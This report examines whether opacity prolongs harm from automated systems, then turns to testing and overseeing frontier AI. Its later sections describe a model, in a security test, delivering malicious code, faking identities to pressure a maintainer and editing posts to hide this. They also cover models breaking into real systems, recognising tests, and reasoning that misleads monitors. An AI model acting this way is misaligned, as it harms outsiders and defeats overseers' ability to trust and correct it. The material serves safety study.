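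The people harmed also differ in how much pressure they can put on the organisations that use these systems. When a well-known software developer complained about his wife's Apple Card limit, New York's financial regulator investigated, though it found no unlawful discrimination. Robodebt continued for almost three years after a national welfare council had identified a real fault. Narayanan notes that employers use automated personality tests mainly for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build the tests.

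Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for such differences in 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They found some evidence that organisations harmed by AI received fuller responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users might get a blog post. The evidence is weak because only 48 of the incidents had any recorded response.

Power also can't explain everything. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within five months of the first crash, much sooner than the government ended Robodebt, but hundreds of deaths attract attention whoever the victims are. Richards and colleagues found that the greatest demand for new laws followed incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes. Public anger can therefore lead to action even when victims have nobody to sue.

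Of these seven conditions, contestability and the deployer's incentives best explain why the benefit scandals continued after people knew about the faults. Valid targets, testing and feedback seem more important in medicine, where most people involved wanted accurate results but lacked evidence. This judgement rests on a few cases in which several conditions occurred together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

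### Does opacity make harm last longer?

A more modest version of the original claim is that opacity has little effect on whether harm occurs but makes it last longer. To test this, it helps to divide the duration into three parts:

*duration = time to notice the harm + time to find the cause + time to act*

Technical opacity could slow the first two steps. It should affect the third only if the owner uses complexity as an excuse for delay or if engineers don't know how to repair the model.

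Robodebt is a counterexample because most of its duration came from the third step. It ran for about 52 months, from July 2015 to November 2019. About 35 of those months came after the welfare council's letter explained the fault, so two-thirds of the delay was not due to difficulty understanding the rule.

The kidney equation is a counterexample for a different reason. Much of its 23-year delay came from the first step, because doctors could see the race coefficient but did not notice that it did harm.

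The technically opaque systems in the table don't support the claim either. Regulators or companies acted on the Uber, Cruise and Waymo faults within months. Tesla's problem lasted more than seven years, from a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 (described by Richards and colleagues) to the 2023 recall, but investigators had understood for years that drivers weren't paying attention. These are all vehicles, though, which leave sensor logs and visible wreckage. The table contains no system that was clearly a black box and made harmful decisions about benefits, loans or liberty. It therefore doesn't test Rudin's prediction that faults last longer in such models, and the prediction could still be true on average despite the counterexamples.

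The modest claim fits secrecy better. Michigan claimants couldn't get the evidence against them, pilots didn't know MCAS existed, and researchers rarely get the data needed to audit a commercial health score. But publishing the code would often not have revealed the most important secrets, such as the legal advice that Robodebt's officials concealed and the appeal figures that UnitedHealth's subsidiary kept private.

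Allmendinger and colleagues mention two cases in which disclosing results seems to have helped. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases, outsiders learned how often things went wrong, which put pressure on the owners without anyone having to understand how the failures happened.

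To test this properly, researchers would need to follow faults in comparable legible and black-box systems and record when each fault began, when someone noticed it and when the harm stopped. The European Commission's reporting template for serious incidents has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it doesn't define the end date, which could be when the company repaired the system or when people stopped suffering harm. For Robodebt, those two dates are years apart, because the government stopped averaging in 2019 and many victims are still waiting for compensation. Researchers may also struggle to get the data, since the EU's AI Act requires companies to send these reports to authorities but doesn't require publication.

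## What the evidence implies for frontier AI

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are technically opaque, and people increasingly use them as agents, which work through long tasks by running programs, browsing the web and sending messages. Most of the systems described so far did only one job. Sweden's mammography software and Waymo's cars earned confidence through measured results, although nobody could follow their calculations. Whether frontier models can earn confidence the same way depends on conditions that those two systems largely met.

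### When results can stand in for understanding

Validating a system by its track record works when the system handles many similar cases, somebody observes the outcomes, harm stays limited while the evidence builds up, and the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. The Swedish mammography trial met these conditions. The software read one kind of image under radiologists' supervision, doctors recorded the cancers that screening missed, and the software could not distinguish a trial from ordinary clinical use.

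General-purpose models don't handle a set of similar cases. The same model may draft a letter, repair a program and advise someone about a rash, and its error rate on letters is a poor guide to the reliability of its advice on rashes. An agent may also take hundreds of steps on one task and end up in a situation that no tester set up.

Outcomes can be hard to observe even with complete records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August 2026, in transcripts the search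 had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The amount of harm an agent can do depends largely on what it can access. Bad advice from a chatbot that only answers questions does harm only if a person acts on it, whereas an agent with passwords and internet access can act on its own mistakes. A model may also detect when it is being tested and behave differently.

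### What 30,000 clean trials can show

Suppose a model completes 30,000 test tasks without a serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule used above for self-driving cars, the true failure rate could still be as high as

*3 / 30,000 = 1 in 10,000*

At a million uses a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day. This might be acceptable if a failure means a bad summary, but not if it means an attack on a hospital's computers.

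The limit also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of real use. Suppose 2% of real tasks are of a kind that testers never tried, such as long jobs in which every permitted approach has failed, and the model fails on 5% of those. Then

*1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1,000 failures a day*

This is ten times the supposed maximum, and another 30,000 ordinary trials wouldn't reveal it.

A model that recognises tests causes a different problem. Suppose it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share *r* of the trials. Only the other trials provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, so

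*upper limit on failure rate = 3 / (n × (1 − r))*

If the model recognises 99% of the 30,000 trials as tests, only 300 count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, or 10,000 failures a day. If it recognises every trial, the testers can't set an upper limit, however many trials they run.

In April 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported no confirmed case of research sabotage in four frontier models (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). This is useful evidence about those models in the scenarios tested. Less than four months later, a different AISI test led to an attack on real people.

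### An attack during a British security test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security challenge that the institute gave seven models in July 2026. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute ran the challenge 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In ten runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that nobody had authorised. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

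In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

As in the Uber crash, people had made several readable choices that helped this happen. AISI had left internet access on and had no live monitoring designed for the test. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that the challenge could not be solved within its limits. But that mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

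In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tried to find out why the model attacked. During long tasks, the full record of a model's work would grow too long, so the model's notes on its earlier work replace it. The researchers took the notes from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

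With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. With a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well, it still attacked in three of 25. Testing the model only with questions would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for concluding that the person was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

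The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. Three months later, the explanation based on training was still a hypothesis. Technical opacity probably slowed the search for a cause, since nobody could look up the reason for the behaviour in the model. But the researchers also lacked detailed information about how Anthropic had trained the model, which the company could provide without making the model easier to understand.

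### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to see how common this behaviour was. Each challenge began with a record of failed attempts, so the results don't show how often models attack people in ordinary use.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
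|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
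| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 had no failures, but by the 3/*n* rule their true failure rates in scenarios like these could still be as high as 1% and 0.6%. Even those limits are too low, because the runs repeated the same 100 scenarios and so weren't fully independent. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something was in its way, so it might have attacked if the task had been easier.

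Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look much safer, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were being tested. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the apparent improvement is real and how much comes from the newer models being better at recognising tests.

A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use if its surroundings seem fake. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated. The model might have behaved better if the risk to people had seemed real, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

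Real use can also look like a simulation to a model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report in which the model's reasoning suggested that real work was a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model wrote that nothing was real.

### What METR made of Anthropic's risk assessment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers from its models. One section covered *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

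Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models. It also cites tests of the current models, but lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment in high-stakes settings in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher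 risk. Examples that the public version omits also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Limited capability is a sound reason to call today's risk low, but that reason gets weaker with each new model and depends on knowing what the model can do. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated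 research by the company's July models was low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

METR had much better access for the November work, but the public didn't. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, though outsiders can't fully check them. This resembles Talbert's proposal to open systems to auditors without publishing their details.

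### Whether safety requires seeing inside

Researchers in *interpretability* try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its behaviour. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need this understanding before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. He hopes for something like a brain scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power. He cited as an early sign of progress an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

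Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is trying to achieve. They doubt, for example, that testing alone can find a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, and 30,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it.

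They also admit that interpretability research has had little practical effect so far. Many studies use small models and simplified tasks. Changing a language model's instructions or training it further often steers its behaviour better than interpretability methods do. Most of these methods also need direct access to a model's internal numbers, which the owners of many frontier models keep secret.

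Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about how much assurance the field can provide. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current tools leave much of a network unexplained, and that failing to find deception doesn't prove there is none. Passing a series of tests has a similar weakness. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of protection among several.

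Another view puts more weight on testing, containment and outside oversight. The AISI incident supports this, because a human reviewer and ordinary network monitoring limited the damage without anyone understanding the model. But companies may not adopt such protections voluntarily. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Understanding a fault also doesn't help if the people in charge want to keep the system running, as Robodebt showed.

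These positions overlap more than their titles suggest, since Amodei doesn't propose to stop testing models and Nanda doesn't propose to stop studying their internals. Interpretability seems most valuable where testers can't observe outcomes or a model might recognise the test, while institutional controls matter most once someone has found a problem. Combining the two approaches helps only if they fail in different ways. If two checks both rely on the model's own account of what it is doing, one convincing false account could make both fail.

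### Why written reasoning isn't a readable rule

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer. A neural network still computes both the reasoning and the answer, even though the text can look like a legible rule that anyone who sees it can follow.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests this on systems that use language models to match patients with clinical trials. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers changed the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the system again. For example, if the only stated reason was that the trial required stage IV cancer, they changed the recorded stage to IV. If that reason had decided the case, the system should now accept the patient.

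When another language model altered patients' records to remove the stated reasons for rejection, the best system changed its decision in only 65% of cases, and the worst in 27%. Flawed alterations may explain some of the unchanged decisions, because a clinician judged only about 80% of the alterations valid. If none of the invalid alterations affected a decision, the best system's rate among the valid ones would be 65 / 80, or 81%. Even then, it would still reject about one in five patients after the stated reasons were removed. The records were synthetic and the language models weren't the newest, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

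The researchers also built an alternative, VERDICT, which uses a language model to translate the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical statements. A separate program then works out whether the patient qualifies and which facts would change the result. Anyone who understands the notation can check that step. Translation errors affected ten of 363 decisions, but a reader can check the translation against the original text. The decision therefore follows a readable rule, although the model that does the translation remains opaque.

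Written reasoning is still useful evidence, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe it as crucial to their investigation. But they also report Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's false reasoning made the action look acceptable. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful for oversight. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

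### Letting an AI prescribe acne treatment

Utah offers an example of how to introduce an opaque system gradually. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

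Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The doctors can do all of this without knowing how the AI reaches a decision.

If doctors found no serious mistakes in the first 100 cases, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without one, the upper limit would be 0.6%. These samples are too small to reveal a rare reaction, but the restricted list of treatments should keep most mistakes from doing serious damage. The cases are also similar to one another, and patients can report whether their skin has improved.

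The doctors' approval is weaker evidence than it may seem. As in the mammogram experiments, someone who sees a system's suggestion before forming their own view may miss things. Doctors could avoid this in some cases by choosing a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

The weekly sample may also be slow to catch new faults. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 patients a week, doctors check 20 of them, and an update causes mistakes in 1% of cases. The chance that a week's sample includes at least one mistake is

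*1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%*

A mistake would take five or six weeks on average to appear in the sample, by which time about 55 patients would have received a wrong prescription. That delay may be tolerable for acne cream, but it would be far too long for a drug that could kill someone.

### Routine decisions and rare catastrophes

The earlier evidence applies fairly well when organisations use frontier models for routine decisions about benefits, loans or medical referrals. The conditions that mattered for older systems, such as a valid target and a practical way to appeal, still matter. Auditors can also measure results in the same way for a language model as for a formula. If officials recheck 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and find 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 1% and 3%.

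Language models need some extra checks. A formula gives the same answer whenever someone enters the same facts, but a language model may not, so auditors should submit some cases more than once. In the clinical-trial study, the language-model systems followed a written policy on missing information in only 71–81% of decisions, even after the researchers had applied the policy to each requirement for them. A supplier's update to a model that thousands of organisations use could also give all of them a new fault on the same day.

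The evidence applies poorly to rare catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands of people or a loss of control over AI systems. In the automated decision systems studied, total harm was the number of decisions multiplied by the share that were wrong, the harm from each error and the time until correction. Finding faults quickly kept that total down, but when a single failure is catastrophic, correction comes too late to prevent most of the harm.

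Testing can't fill the gap by sheer numbers. A model used a million times a day completes 365 million uses a year. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below about 1% a year, the failure rate would have to be below 1 in 36.5 billion uses. Demonstrating this with clean trials alone would take

*3 × 36.5 billion ≈ 110 billion trials*

At a million trials a day, that is 300 years, and the result would still depend on the model not recognising the tests.

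For such harms, the methods of aviation engineers are a better guide than the record of any benefits system. They include limiting what an agent can reach, adding independent safeguards and planning for each one to fail. Companies also have to check that the safeguards are working. According to the commentary on Anthropic's assessment, a gap in one of the company's filters, in an area covering chemical and biological weapons, went unnoticed for eleven months.

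The earlier cases also can't show that opacity is harmless in frontier AI. Robodebt's critics could use victims' payslips to prove its rule wrong, but before a first AI catastrophe there are no victims to supply such evidence. A reliable way to see what a model is trying to do would therefore be more valuable here than in any of those cases, though none exists yet.

For now, near misses are among the best evidence available. AISI published its incident report on 4 August 2026, a week after discovering the attack, and other testers could immediately check their own internet access and monitoring.
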